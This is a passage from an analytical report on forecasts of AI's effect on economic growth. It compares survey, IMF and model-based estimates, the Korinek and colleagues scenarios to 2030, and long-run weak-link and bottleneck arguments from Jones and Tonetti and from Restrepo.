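| IMF, January 2026 | World | 2026 | Faster adoption | Up to 0.3 points |
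| IMF, January 2026 | World | Medium term | Faster adoption | 0.1 to 0.8 points a year |
| IMF, October 2025 scenario | World | 2026 | AI shares fall and credit tightens | −0.4 points |
| Cerutti and colleagues | World, by region | Ten years | High or low productivity growth from AI | Possibly more than twice as large in rich countries as in poor ones |
| Barhoumi and colleagues, baseline | World | Five years | Very capable AI, much friction | Positive, no figure |
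| Barhoumi and colleagues, runaway | World | Five years | The same AI, little friction | Larger, no figure |
| World Bank, June 2026 | World | Longer-run potential growth | Illustrative productivity gains from AI | "Significantly" different growth path |

The survey's figures and the IMF's aren't directly comparable. The survey varies what AI can do and leaves respondents to judge adoption, while the IMF varies adoption and adds the effect to a forecast that already includes some AI. The survey's figures are also for the United States, while the IMF's are for the world. The United States accounts for about 15 percent of world output as the IMF weights it, so an extra 1.5 points of growth there alone would add only about 0.2 points to world growth. An extra 0.8 points for the whole world would therefore be more surprising than an extra 1.5 points for the United States.

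Cerutti and colleagues measure how much higher GDP is after ten years. Their results become growth rates only if the gain arrives evenly.

### Whether modest growth is compatible with general AI

Cunningham also objects that forecasts of modest growth are hard to reconcile with the imminent arrival of general AI. If machines will soon be able to do almost all paid work, an extra percentage point or two of growth seems far too little.

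The economists' overall forecasts don't have this problem, because they consider rapid progress unlikely. Weighting their median growth forecast for each scenario by its probability gives:

0.39 × 2.0 + 0.47 × 2.6 + 0.14 × 3.3 ≈ 2.5

Even if forecasters expected rapid progress to bring 10 percent growth, their overall forecast would be only 3.4 percent. Cunningham's objection applies to the 3.3 and 3.5 percent growth that economists forecast if progress is rapid.

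Slow adoption is enough to explain economists' growth forecasts for the late 2020s. They expect AI to assist with 24 percent of working hours in 2030 if it progresses rapidly, up from about 3 percent in 2024. The survey's definition of ability also supports these forecasts. AI meets the standard once it is as cheap as a person, and replacing a worker with a machine that costs the same saves nothing at first.

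This answer is much less convincing for the late 2040s. Economists expect AI to assist with 62 percent of working hours by 2050 in the rapid scenario, so they don't think firms will ignore it. AI that cost as much as human workers in 2030 would also be far cheaper by then. If chip prices kept falling about tenfold every eight years, running the same AI in 2046 would cost about a hundredth as much.

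But the extra growth the economists forecast under rapid progress is small, even when added up over decades. If growth moves steadily from their figure for the late 2020s to their figure for the late 2040s, the US economy in 2050 would be about 40 percent larger under rapid progress than under slow progress. In the most extreme scenario by Korinek and colleagues, AI raises GDP by 32 percent by 2030.

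Under the weak-link formula, if σ is 0.3 and displaced workers stay idle, a 40 percent gain requires infinitely productive machines to take over tasks that make up only about 54 percent of spending. If σ is 0.5, 29 percent is enough. The survey describes AI that surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. For such AI to produce a gain of only 40 percent, firms would have to leave much of its ability unused for twenty years, the law would have to reserve a great deal of work for people, or a disaster would have to cancel out most of the benefit.

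A more likely explanation is that many respondents imagined weaker AI than the text describes. Those who departed from the text mostly assumed slower progress in robotics, which leaves physical work to people. AI that could do only computer work would raise output by about 50 percent, close to the economists' 40 percent, if we use Jones and Tonetti's cost shares, set σ to 0.5 and assume displaced workers stay idle. If this explanation is right, Cunningham is partly right, because some of the apparent disagreement about economics is about what AI will be able to do.

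But the AI experts' forecasts count against his view, because they know the technology well and half of them still forecast growth of 5.3 percent or less in the late 2040s under rapid AI progress. Financial markets also provide little evidence for it. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, so widespread belief in very fast growth should push up interest rates after inflation. Barhoumi and colleagues see limited evidence of this in current rates, though investors may be making the same mistake as the economists.

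### A bet on 15 percent growth

One bet in this debate is on whether annual growth in US output per person will reach 15 percent by 2033. The United States has grown that fast before, but only while mobilising for the Second World War. If AI sustained that rate, output per person would increase fivefold in eleven or twelve years.

In the survey's pooled forecasts from economists, AI experts and superforecasters, the chance that growth averages more than 10 percent in 2025–2029 rounds to zero. Assuming rapid AI progress, the chance is 1.5 percent for economists and about 3.5 percent for the other two groups. These figures cover an earlier period and a five-year average, which is less likely to exceed 10 percent than growth in a single year. They also come from bell-shaped curves fitted to three answers per person, a method that gives little information about extreme outcomes.

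The bet would resolve much of the disagreement if the optimist won, but far less if the sceptic did. The sceptic would still win if output per person grew by 8 percent in 2033, which is four times its historical rate.

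## What partial automation could add by 2030

People who answer a growth survey judge AI's ability, its adoption and its economic effects all at once, so their forecasts can't show how much each assumption contributes. A model with separate inputs can show each contribution. Korinek and colleagues built such a model of the US economy up to the start of 2030, published by Anthropic. They run it for three scenarios, called modest, substantial and extreme, and don't say how likely each one is.

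In this model, AI does only cognitive work, meaning jobs in management, the professions, sales and offices, which employ 62 percent of American workers. Electricians and builders keep all their tasks, so automation is partial even in the extreme scenario.

### The inputs

| Input | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI affects, as a share of all human work, weighted by pay | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
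| Share of the instances of those tasks on which people use AI | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Gain per instance, in logarithms | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Part of AI's work that replaces a worker instead of assisting one | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for every 100 automated | – | 50 | 25 | 0 |

A gain of 0.30 means the same spending buys 35 percent more of the task, and a gain of 0.80 means it buys more than twice as much.

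Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of work done with AI. It starts at 1.4 percent in mid-2026 and reaches 4, 12 or 30 percent by 2030, depending on the scenario, so the extreme scenario needs a 21-fold increase in three and a half years. The starting values are rough. The 14 percent comes from data on how people use Claude. The 10 percent is a judgement by Korinek and colleagues. They started from the Census Bureau's survey of firms and lowered its figure because a firm that uses AI rarely uses it for most of its work.

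### From the inputs to GDP

The first three inputs multiply together:

Modest: 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.012

Substantial: 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.054

Extreme: 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.24

Each input in the extreme scenario is 2.5 to 3 times as large as in the modest one, so the product of the inputs is 20 times as large. The table compares these products with the model's results, all relative to an economy without AI.

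| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of the three inputs | 1.2% | 5.4% | 24% |
| TFP gain | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Extra capital | 2.3% | 13.8% | 56.3% |
| GDP gain | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |

GDP rises by a third to a half more than the product, for reasons that partly offset each other. Pay makes up only 60 percent of spending, so TFP rises by about 0.6 times the product. Extra capital then adds more than the TFP gain itself. When a machine takes over a task, somebody has to pay for the machine, and the worker it replaces can produce something else. AI also raises the return on capital, from 6.5 to 8.3 percent a year in the extreme scenario, which attracts more investment. Capital receives 40 percent of income, so roughly:

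GDP gain ≈ TFP gain + 0.4 × extra capital

For the substantial scenario, this gives 3.1 + 5.5 = 8.6 percent, close to the model's 8.3. For the extreme scenario, it gives 36 percent, compared with the model's 32, mainly because unemployment rises to 11.9 percent and people without jobs produce nothing. Faster research adds well under 1 percent in every scenario.

Extra capital raises GDP, but its owners would expect their normal return on it and would have to replace it as it wore out. In the extreme scenario, these costs equal about 22 percent of what GDP would have been without AI, or two-thirds of the whole GDP gain. The 13.4 percent rise in TFP is therefore a better measure of how much richer AI makes the country.

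### Which input matters most

The results below are new calculations using formulas published by Korinek and colleagues, which let readers change one input and keep the rest. The formulas assume that displaced workers find other jobs immediately. This assumption makes almost no difference in the modest scenario, but it raises the extreme scenario's GDP gain from 32 to 43 percent.

| Input changed | Extreme scenario with this input at its modest value: GDP gain | The same: TFP gain | Modest scenario with this input at its extreme value: GDP gain |
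|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 13% | 1.6% |
| How much people use AI | 12% | 4% | 4.9% |
| Share of tasks affected | 14% | 5% | 4.1% |
| Replacing or assisting workers, and new tasks | 24% | 13% | 3.5% |
| Gain per task | 31% | 5% | 2.7% |

How much AI is used on the tasks it affects has the largest effect on GDP, whether up or down, closely followed by the share of tasks affected. This is partly because use varies most between the scenarios, tripling from the modest to the extreme setting. In the model, doubling the share of tasks AI affects has exactly the same effect as doubling its use on them.

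The gain per task matters least for GDP, although it has a large effect on TFP. If AI replaces workers on 27 percent of all work but is only modestly better at it, GDP still rises by 31 percent, because investors supply 63 percent more capital and the displaced workers move to other work. But wages fall by about 9 percent.

The row for use combines AI of extreme ability with modest adoption:

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.08

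Slow adoption could keep AI's effect on GDP close to the substantial scenario's, even if the technology advances as fast as the extreme scenario assumes. With full employment, GDP would end up 12 percent higher than without AI, compared with 9 percent in the substantial scenario. The gain would be 7 percent if AI also replaced workers in only half of the work it did and new human tasks appeared at the modest scenario's rate.

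Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, expects AI to keep improving very fast but to spread through the economy more slowly than most people assume, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*.

The model has no separate input for regulation. A licensing rule or a mandatory human review would appear as lower use of AI, so the 12 percent is a fair estimate for a country that has very capable AI and restricts it heavily until 2030. But use eventually rises to 100 percent in the model, so every obstacle is temporary, and the model cannot represent work that the law permanently reserves for people.

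### How growth reaches 15 percent a year

In the extreme scenario, GDP is 16.6 percent larger in January 2030 than a year earlier, even though AI then does less than a third of all work. The paper gives this growth as 15.4 percent because it measures growth in logarithms. Growth depends on how fast AI takes over new work rather than on how much it already does.

Korinek and colleagues end their scenario at 2030, mostly because they leave out robots, but extending its adoption curves shows what it implies about later years.

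| At the start of | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | 2032 | 2033 | 2034 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work done with AI | 3% | 7% | 17% | 30% | 42% | 51% | 57% | 60% | 61% |

AI automates 13 percent of all work during 2029. The gain on each task also rises that year from 0.70 to 0.80, so the product of the three inputs doubles from 0.12 to 0.24. Half of the total gain since 2024 arrives in 2029, along with the capital that the newly automated tasks require.

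That pace can't last, because AI can take over only 62 percent of work in the model. On the extended curves, AI automates another 9 percent of work during 2031 and about 1 percent during 2034. After that, AI could add to growth only by improving at work it already does or by moving into physical work. The 15 percent growth rate occurs near the fastest point of the transition, while the scenario's average between mid-2026 and the start of 2030 is about 10 percent a year.

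Anthropic's web page *What will our economic future look like?*, where readers can try their own inputs, describes an economy that doubles every four and a half years. That is the correct doubling time for 15 percent growth, but the scenario doesn't show growth staying at that rate for that long.

The other two scenarios are much closer to past growth rates. Growth in the year to January 2030 is 2.4 percent in the modest scenario and 5.4 percent in the substantial one, compared with 4.7 percent in 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom. By contrast, Epoch AI's GATE model, on its default settings, gives 23 percent growth in 2027, which Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* calls far too aggressive to be plausible.

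### How much capital the scenarios need

Since capital supplies more than half of the GDP gain, the results depend on how readily investors provide it. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in what capital earns before depreciation. They halved a published long-run estimate of about 6 because people need time to save. They acknowledge that saving at historical rates would produce a smaller increase over five years, but argue that data centres take only a year or two to build and that investors from all over the world can fund them. The table shows their results for other values.

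| Extra capital for each 1% rise in its earnings | GDP gain, substantial | GDP gain, extreme | Average wage, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.4% | 21.3% | −9.2% |
| 3% (main results) | 8.3% | 32.4% | +9.7% |
| 6% | 9.1% | 37.2% | +18.3% |
| Unlimited at today's return | 10.0% | 43.3% | +30.1% |

The GDP gain in the extreme scenario doubles between the top and bottom rows, and average wages go from falling to rising. When capital is scarce, its owners can charge more for it, and workers get less of the gain.

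The lower rows seem optimistic for 2030 because they require so much investment. The model's economy has about $3.50 of capital for every dollar of annual GDP. Without AI, GDP in 2030 would be about $33.5 trillion, so 56 percent more capital means roughly $66 trillion of extra investment, nearly all of it after mid-2026. A country that invested a fifth of its GDP would normally invest about $22 trillion in that time. Americans and foreign investors would have to invest about three times that amount on top of it. Even the top row requires an extra $39 trillion. The substantial scenario requires $16 trillion, which would still be a huge investment boom.

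The paper doesn't model saving, so it doesn't test whether anyone could save, borrow or build on that scale. Its 32 percent is therefore better read as what AI could add once the necessary investment had been made than as a gain the economy could achieve by January 2030.

### What American adults expect

In August 2026 the polling company Morning Consult asked 10,980 US adults about the model's inputs. Respondents estimated when AI could match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, from writing routine business emails to making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. The company also asked how much people would use AI, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation.

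The median respondent expects AI to be able to do six of the eight tasks by 2030 and people to use it for 40 percent of what it can do. Respondents disagree most about time savings. About 30 percent say AI saves no time even on a task that suits it, while 49 percent say it at least halves the time.

Korinek and colleagues ran the model separately for each of the 3,259 people who answered every question about 2030. The median result is a GDP gain of 8.6 percent and growth of 5.3 percent a year, very close to the substantial scenario. The middle half of the GDP gains ranges from 3 to 19 percent.

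Nobody in this survey forecast GDP, though. The model calculated it from their answers, using the substantial scenario's values for everything the survey didn't ask about, such as the supply of capital. When Karger and colleagues asked members of the public directly about average growth over 2025–2029, the median answer was 2.4 percent. A five-year average isn't directly comparable with the model's figure, but the gap is large enough to suggest that few people expect the growth that the survey answers imply.

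The list of tasks probably also exaggerates how capable people expect AI to be. Based on answers about the eight tasks, the median person in a cognitive job expects AI to handle 71 percent of cognitive work by 2030. But when asked about their own hours, these workers gave a median answer of 27 percent. With the other median answers unchanged, replacing 71 percent with 27 percent cuts the GDP gain from about 11 percent to 4 percent. People may underestimate how exposed their own jobs are, but they know those jobs better than they know contract law or bookkeeping.

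### Omissions and outside criticism

Leaving out robots makes the estimates too low if machines learn physical work quickly. Other omissions make them too high. The model contains no recessions or financial crises, and it assumes somebody buys whatever the economy can produce. Nolan objects that mass job losses would normally reduce spending. This objection is most serious for the extreme scenario, where workers as a group earn only 0.5 percent more than they would without AI while the owners of capital earn 81 percent more. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) points out that the model also omits political obstacles, such as opposition to data centres and demands to pause AI development.

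Gizmodo's *Anthropic Builds Model to Predict Economy in 2030* mocks the model for omitting a scenario in which AI kills everyone, since an Anthropic safety researcher had just put the chance of that within a decade above 10 percent. It also criticises the model for ignoring a possible AI bubble. According to the article, the most extreme settings on the web page give an economy about 50 percent larger than today's, with nearly 30 percent unemployment.

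Anthropic reports that some economists who commented on a draft considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data. Some doubted that the occupations most exposed to AI would shrink at all. More than one argued that the model may underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

One of those reviewers, Ben Moll, published a case against double-digit growth with Alex Imas on the day the model came out. They suggest 4 to 5 percent a year as a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. The model's middle case, the substantial scenario, averages a little over 4 percent from mid-2026 to 2030, so it roughly matches their pace, though not how long they expect it to last. Moll and Imas argue that growth above 10 percent requires five things at once: fast automation across the whole economy,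 continued high spending on whatever AI makes cheap, enough buyers and investment, no destructive AI-driven cyber incidents, and AI that automates research. The extreme scenario assumes most of these.

The gain per task is also uncertain. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's head of economics, told Nolan that apart from coding agents, AI companies have not yet built a product that meaningfully raises the productivity of most white-collar workers. If so, even the modest scenario's 35 percent is too high for much of the work it covers.

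Anthropic has an interest in these forecasts because it sells the technology, large forecasts make the company look more valuable, and it says the model will inform the policies it proposes. However, the inputs don't look inflated to serve that interest. An earlier Anthropic study of conversations with Claude put the gain per task at 1.6 in logarithms, a fivefold speed-up, and Korinek and colleagues start from about a quarter of that logarithmic figure. A forecast of 12 percent unemployment also does little to promote the technology.

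The choice of scenarios deserves more suspicion. Even the modest one raises GDP by 1.6 percent within six years, slightly more than Acemoglu, a sceptic, expects in ten. Nothing in the model makes the middle scenario's gain of 8.3 percent the most likely result. It looks cautious because the scenarios range from 1.6 to 32 percent.

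## How long-run growth depends on the last few percent of tasks

The forecast by Korinek and colleagues ends in 2030, when AI does at most 30 percent of the work. A forecast for later decades also depends on how close AI comes to doing all of it. If tasks are weak links, the limit on output is three to ten times higher when people do 1 percent of the work than when they do 10 percent, and it disappears only when they do none.

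### Output when machines do almost everything

The table applies the weak-link formula to large shares of the economy's tasks, weighted by what people earn for doing them today. It assumes that machines become infinitely productive at the tasks they take over, people keep doing the same amount of everything else, and buildings and equipment grow as fast as output.

| Share of tasks automated, by cost | Output compared with today, σ = 0.3 | Output compared with today, σ = 0.5 |
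|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 7.2 times | 100 times |
| 100% | No ceiling | No ceiling |

Output in this formula depends only on the share of work left to people. Each time that share halves, output rises by 35 percent if σ is 0.3 and doubles if σ is 0.5. Going from 98 to 99 percent automation therefore raises output by the same proportion as automating the first half of all tasks. This follows from Baumol's cost disease. Once machines do 98 percent of tasks for almost nothing, nearly all spending goes to the other 2 percent, so automating half of those tasks removes half of what the economy still pays for.

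If σ is low, machines can bring output close to its ceiling without being infinitely productive. Suppose they do 99 percent of the tasks and produce ten times as much of each as people did. At σ = 0.3, output rises to 6.1 times its starting level, most of the way to the ceiling of 7.2. At σ = 0.5, it rises to 9.2 times, far below the ceiling of 100. With a low σ, further growth soon has to come from automating more of the remaining tasks.

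Growth can still be fast before output reaches the ceiling. Reaching 100 times today's output in 30 years would take growth of almost 17 percent a year, and 7.2 times would take 6.8 percent. The ceiling is much higher if displaced workers can all move into the remaining tasks. With 99 percent automation, it is then about 720 times today's output at σ = 0.3 and 10,000 times at σ = 0.5. But it stays finite for any automated share below 100 percent, and once output reaches it, the economy grows only as fast as people get better at the remaining tasks.

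### Two speeds and three endings

Jones and Tonetti simulate how quickly the human share might shrink. In their model, research produces ideas, ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and higher output pays for more research. In the simulation, people get better at their own tasks by 0.5 percent a year, and σ is 0.3.

Jones and Tonetti run their model at two speeds. In the slow simulation, machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, the gap they estimate for US private business since 1950. In the fast simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as they did in computer and electronics manufacturing, where the gap was 9.5 points. Each simulation has three possible endings: people keep 3 percent of tasks forever, the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it, or machines take over every task by some date. The table gives growth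 in income per person from the March 2026 version of the paper.

| | Slow: machines' lead is 3.6 points | Fast: machines' lead is 9.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in the coming decades | 2% at the start, 2.5% by 2075 | 4.2% at the start, over 6% by 2030, almost 10% by 2040 |
| People keep 3% of tasks | Growth eventually falls to about 0.5% | Growth eventually falls to about 0.5% |
| Human share shrinks towards zero | Growth rises very slowly towards 19% | Income becomes infinite before 2060 |
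| Machines take over every task | Growth explodes in the distant future | Income becomes infinite before 2060 |

In the slow simulation, the paths to the three endings are "indistinguishable for the next 75 years". In all three, income in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be if growth stayed constant. Economists could therefore collect data for the rest of the century without learning whether growth would eventually collapse or explode. Balsinde, who summarised the February seminar on an earlier draft, puts the date at which income becomes infinite under full automation about two centuries away.

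Automation takes a long time to reach the last few percent of tasks because machines take over only a small share of the remaining ones each year. By Jones and Tonetti's count, which weights all tasks equally, people still did 19 percent of tasks in 2023, and machines had been taking over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. At that pace, the human share would take 78 years to fall to 5 percent and about 170 years to fall to 1 percent. At 4 percent a year, roughly the pace in the computer industry, those declines would take 33 and 72 years. In the simulations, the human share falls to these levels sooner because automation speeds up as ideas accumulate.

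The endings also differ in who receives the income. If machines take over everything, all income eventually goes to the owners of capital. If people keep 3 percent of tasks, all income eventually goes to workers, because machines' output becomes so cheap that nobody spends much on it. In the middle ending, capital's share of income stays near today's level, at about 36 percent.

### How fragile the long-run rates are

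The 19 percent growth rate in the slow simulation's middle ending shouldn't be taken as a forecast. It depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ (phi), which measures how strongly the loop from ideas to automation to output and back to ideas reinforces itself. With population growth of 1 percent a year, long-run growth is:

growth = Φ × 1% / (1 − Φ)

In the slow simulation, Φ is 0.95 and growth settles at 19 percent. If Φ were 0.90, growth would settle at 9 percent, and if Φ were above 1, growth would explode. The fast simulation has a Φ of about 2.

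Jones and Tonetti also show how to approximate Φ from historical data. They add people's own rate of improvement to the automation rate divided by (1 − σ), then divide by past GDP growth:

Φ ≈ (0.5 + 1.7/0.7) / 3 ≈ 0.98

Changing σ to 0.5 raises Φ to 1.3, so growth would eventually explode in the slow simulation too. Halving the automation rate, which is based on a chatbot's estimates, lowers Φ to 0.57 and long-run growth to 1.3 percent. The inputs are uncertain enough that the long-run outcome could be anything from stagnation to explosion. The prediction of a slow start is more reliable, because weak links hold growth back for decades even when Φ is 2.

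The dates in the fast simulation also need care, because it begins with growth at 4.2 percent, about twice the actual American rate. It seems better to count from whenever machines across the economy begin to improve as computers did, if they ever do. In the simulation, weak links disappear about 40 years after that point.

The figures are also still changing. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti put income in 2060 at 19 percent above trend instead of 13 percent. In slides he presented in May, Jones raised the highest growth rate marked in the fast simulation from 9.6 to 13 percent. A blogger at Bayesian Investor who heard Jones speak dates that rate to 2040.

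### Why some tasks might stay with people

A task can stay human because the law reserves it for people or, more simply, because machines can't do it. Jones and Tonetti give five examples of work that people seem likely to keep for at least several decades: helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport. Most of these require physical work and judgement in places that aren't set up for machines. They fit Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that abilities people find effortless, such as walking and seeing, tend to be the hardest for machines. A task puts a permanent ceiling on output only if machines never learn to do it.

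Even when machines can do a task, automating all of it may also cost too much. Li and colleagues measure how much human work a computer vision system replaces as its developer spends more on it. For a yes-or-no judgement, such as whether a part has a defect, a small system replaces 80 percent of the work. Four times as much data, five times as much training and a model twenty times as large raise that to only 91 percent. For a task with 500 possible answers, the same increases raise the share from 35 to 75 percent.

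Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement in the long run, not just a stage on the way to full automation. Their own results suggest this depends on who pays for the system. The table shows what share of pay for vision tasks is worth automating.

| Who shares one system | Worth automating in total | Through full automation |
|---|---|---|
| One firm | 10.8% | 2.4% |
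| The whole economy | 99.6% | 95.8% |

If all work had the same economics as vision tasks, the weak-link formula at σ = 0.5 would cap output at 1.12 times today's level when each firm builds its own system, and at 250 times when everyone shares one. This is only an illustration, because existing vision systems could profitably replace work that accounts for less than 4 percent of all American pay. The 250-fold figure is also an upper bound, since it assumes that a task is the same in every workplace. But AI companies already sell one model to millions of customers, which is closer to everyone sharing a system than to each firm building its own.

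Cost disease makes it even less likely that some tasks will always be left to humans. Li and colleagues use today's pay to determine when more accuracy is worth buying. But if pay for the remaining tasks rose many times over, a firm would spend far more to raise the share of labor it replaces from 91 percent to 99 percent.

Buyers may also insist on a person even if a machine does the job equally well. The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo doubts that this would last. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), he asks whether anyone would still insist on a human therapist if an AI matched the best in the world, knew the patient perfectly, never tired and was always available. He also asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a better AI doctor because it lacked a human touch. He thinks a machine can make up for almost any such lack with enough computing power, so the preference for a person amounts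 to making the work more expensive to automate.

This argument relies on imagined cases, with no data on what people buy. It is persuasive for medicine, where patients mostly want to get well. It works less well for sport, where the audience wants to see what a person can do, which no amount of computing can provide. How much this preference for human work matters for growth depends on whether the economy needs that work.

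### Work that growth can do without

Restrepo's main contribution is to distinguish work that is essential for growth from work that isn't. He calls work a bottleneck if, for output to grow without limit, either the amount of that work or the value of an extra hour of it must also grow without limit. He calls work supplementary if output can grow without limit while both stay limited. His suggested bottlenecks include producing energy, feeding and sheltering people, logistics, science and national security. His examples of supplementary work include arts and crafts, hospitality, design, customer support and the work of judges.

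Restrepo then makes two assumptions: that enough computing power can do any task at some finite cost, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. (He counts the energy and machinery needed for physical work as part of computing.) Under these assumptions the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work, though it may leave some supplementary work to people. Output becomes a sum:

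output = A × (computing power + human work in equivalent computing power) + supplementary human work

A is the output from one unit of computing power. Because the terms add, a fixed amount of human work no longer limits the total. Suppose computing contributes 100 units of output and people contribute 10. If computing power doubles ten times, total output rises from 110 to about 102,400, while people still contribute 10. In *Discussion*, their published comment on the chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) describe this as separating growth from human labour.

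Human work can't become a weak link here because a machine substitute limits its price. If judges' pay rose above the cost of the computing needed to replace them, machines would do their work. In the weak-link formula, nothing can replace the tasks left to people, and output can't grow without limit unless the amount of that work does too, so each of those tasks is a bottleneck in Restrepo's sense.

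Growth in his model equals the growth of computing power, or more if machines also do research:

growth = growth of computing power × (1 + 1/β)

Here β measures how much harder discoveries become as knowledge accumulates. Jones and Tonetti's assumption about research corresponds to a β of 3. With that β, if computing power grew by 30 percent a year, output would grow by 40 percent a year, even if people still performed in theatres and sat as judges.

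Restrepo emphasises that this is fast exponential growth without a singularity. But he assumes the growth rate of computing power instead of deriving it, so his model leaves out the loop in which higher output pays for more chips. That loop is what makes growth accelerate in the models of Davidson and colleagues. His result therefore shows that leftover human tasks need not stop growth, but it is weak evidence against an explosion. (Restrepo has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.)

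His first assumption is also open to question. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) instead assumes that some essential physical tasks cannot be automated. With σ at 1, those tasks slow growth but do not cap output. For example, if half of spending goes to physical work that only people can do, and the number of workers and their productivity stay constant, 20 percent annual growth in computing power raises output by 10 percent a year. With σ below 1, the tasks do cap output.

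Bara also works through an example where physical work can be automated but needs ten million times as much computing per hour as mental work. Machines take over mental work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92. These figures depend on invented round numbers, including a workforce of only half a million people and computing power that grows by about 22 percent a year. If computing power doubled every year instead, machines would take over physical work after 27 years. The example mainly shows that even a huge difference in computing requirements only delays automation, as long as computing power keeps growing exponentially.

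Restrepo's distinction changes how one reads Jones and Tonetti's five examples. Professional sport looks supplementary, since an economy could grow for centuries with the same number of football matches. Rewiring buildings looks like a bottleneck, because every new factory and data centre needs an electrician. The business deal could be either. Restrepo's own list is also debatable. Judges may be more essential than he suggests, because a larger economy presumably has more contract disputes. He accepts that the boundary between the two categories depends on future preferences and on how production changes.

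Labour's share of income could eventually show which description fits better. If the last human tasks are bottlenecks, the people who do them will receive a growing share of income. If those tasks are supplementary, or machines can do them at some price, labour's share will fall towards zero.

### Objections to the simulations

The blog Bayesian Investor disputes two assumptions in Jones and Tonetti's simulations: that production requires a fixed list of tasks, and that past automation predicts how quickly machines will take over the remaining ones. The blog's author expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, and thinks AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when systems began to apply what they learned on one task to others. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from that change.

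The author predicts that by around 2030 robots will do general labour about as well as a typical person, and AI will outperform people at whichever of the five example tasks are needed for growth. Tasks such as dementia care and sport might stay human, but they would not hold back an expanding industrial company. After 2030, the remaining weak links would be things like energy instead of human labour. The author also thinks these assumptions would produce explosive growth in Jones and Tonetti's own model, so the disagreement is mostly about dates.

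For the human share of tasks to fall from 19 percent in 2023 to 1 percent in 2040, machines would have to take over about 16 percent of the remaining human tasks every year, more than nine times the pace since 1950. General-purpose robots could do that, because one machine would learn thousands of tasks that engineers used to automate one at a time. The evidence for such robots is thin so far. The blog cites the growing length of tasks that AI can complete and two research projects on robot dexterity, then assumes that progress in mental work will carry over to physical work.

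Restrepo's objection to the fixed list of tasks, that the economy can do without some of them, is stronger than the objection that the list leaves out new tasks. Jones and Tonetti point out that in a weak-link economy a new essential task can easily lower output, because it can become another bottleneck. They also tried a version in which people invent new goods that require new tasks, but it was much more complicated and gave many of the same predictions.

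Coey objects to the structure of the model, which has a single stock of ideas and so can't represent AI research that improves AI in particular. The model also has no digital workers whose numbers firms can increase by investing, and it fixes the returns to research at their historical level, although AI may help scientists find and combine earlier results.

The last point could matter a lot. In the model, permanently doubling research eventually multiplies the stock of ideas by 2^(1/3), or 1.26. If AI raised the exponent to 1/2, Φ in the slow simulation would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4 and growth would eventually explode. It wouldn't explode soon, because the explosion takes 40 years even in the fast simulation, where Φ is about 2. Coey's digital workers would probably change the timing more, since they could start on human tasks as soon as investors paid for them. Nobody has yet run the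 simulations with these changes.

Jones and Tonetti regard their two speeds as extremes and expect the actual outcome to be a mixture. The slow speed is a reasonable low estimate if AI resembles earlier technology. Machines that learn across tasks could improve faster than computer manufacturing did, so the fast speed is not an upper limit.

### What 3, 10 or 30 percent growth requires

The weak-link formula can also be used to calculate the share of work that machines must take over for a growth forecast to come true. The table assumes that growth continues at the given rate for 25 years and that everything else keeps adding 2 percent a year. It again treats machines as infinitely productive, so the shares are minimums.

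| Growth a year | Extra output after 25 years | Nobody moves to the remaining tasks: σ = 0.3 | Nobody moves: σ = 0.5 | All displaced workers move: σ = 0.3 | All move: σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.3 times | 43% | 22% | 16% | 11% |
| 10% | 6.6 times | 98.8% | 85% | 73% | 61% |
| 30% | 430 times | 99.9999% | 99.8% | 98.6% | 95% |

If Jones and Tonetti are right about the past, ordinary 2 percent growth already includes the effect of machines taking over about a third of the remaining human tasks every 25 years. The shares in the table are in addition to that automation.

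Growth could reach a forecast of 3 percent without robots. Machines could supply the extra growth by doing part of today's office work, even if many of the people they replaced never found other jobs. Automation would have to be faster than in the past, though, since growth in the slow simulation reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075.

Automating all cognitive work is barely enough for 10 percent growth, and only in the most favourable case. Korinek and colleagues put cognitive jobs at 62 percent of employment, and the lowest share in the 10 percent row is 61 percent. If σ is lower, or if displaced workers can't easily become electricians and nurses, machines would also have to do between 30 percent and nearly all of the physical work by mid-century.

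For growth to reach 30 percent a year for 25 years, machines would have to do practically everything growth needs. Jones says even a more modest acceleration requires automating "the vast majority of the weak links". Ten years of 30 percent growth would require less automation, between 70 and 99.7 percent of tasks, depending on σ and on how many people move. To keep growing at that rate, the economy would need either full automation or Restrepo's version of it, in which people do only tasks that aren't necessary for growth. In his model, with β at 3, computing power would then have to grow by 22.5 percent a year throughout the forecast period.

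## Whether capital, materials and demand would still limit growth

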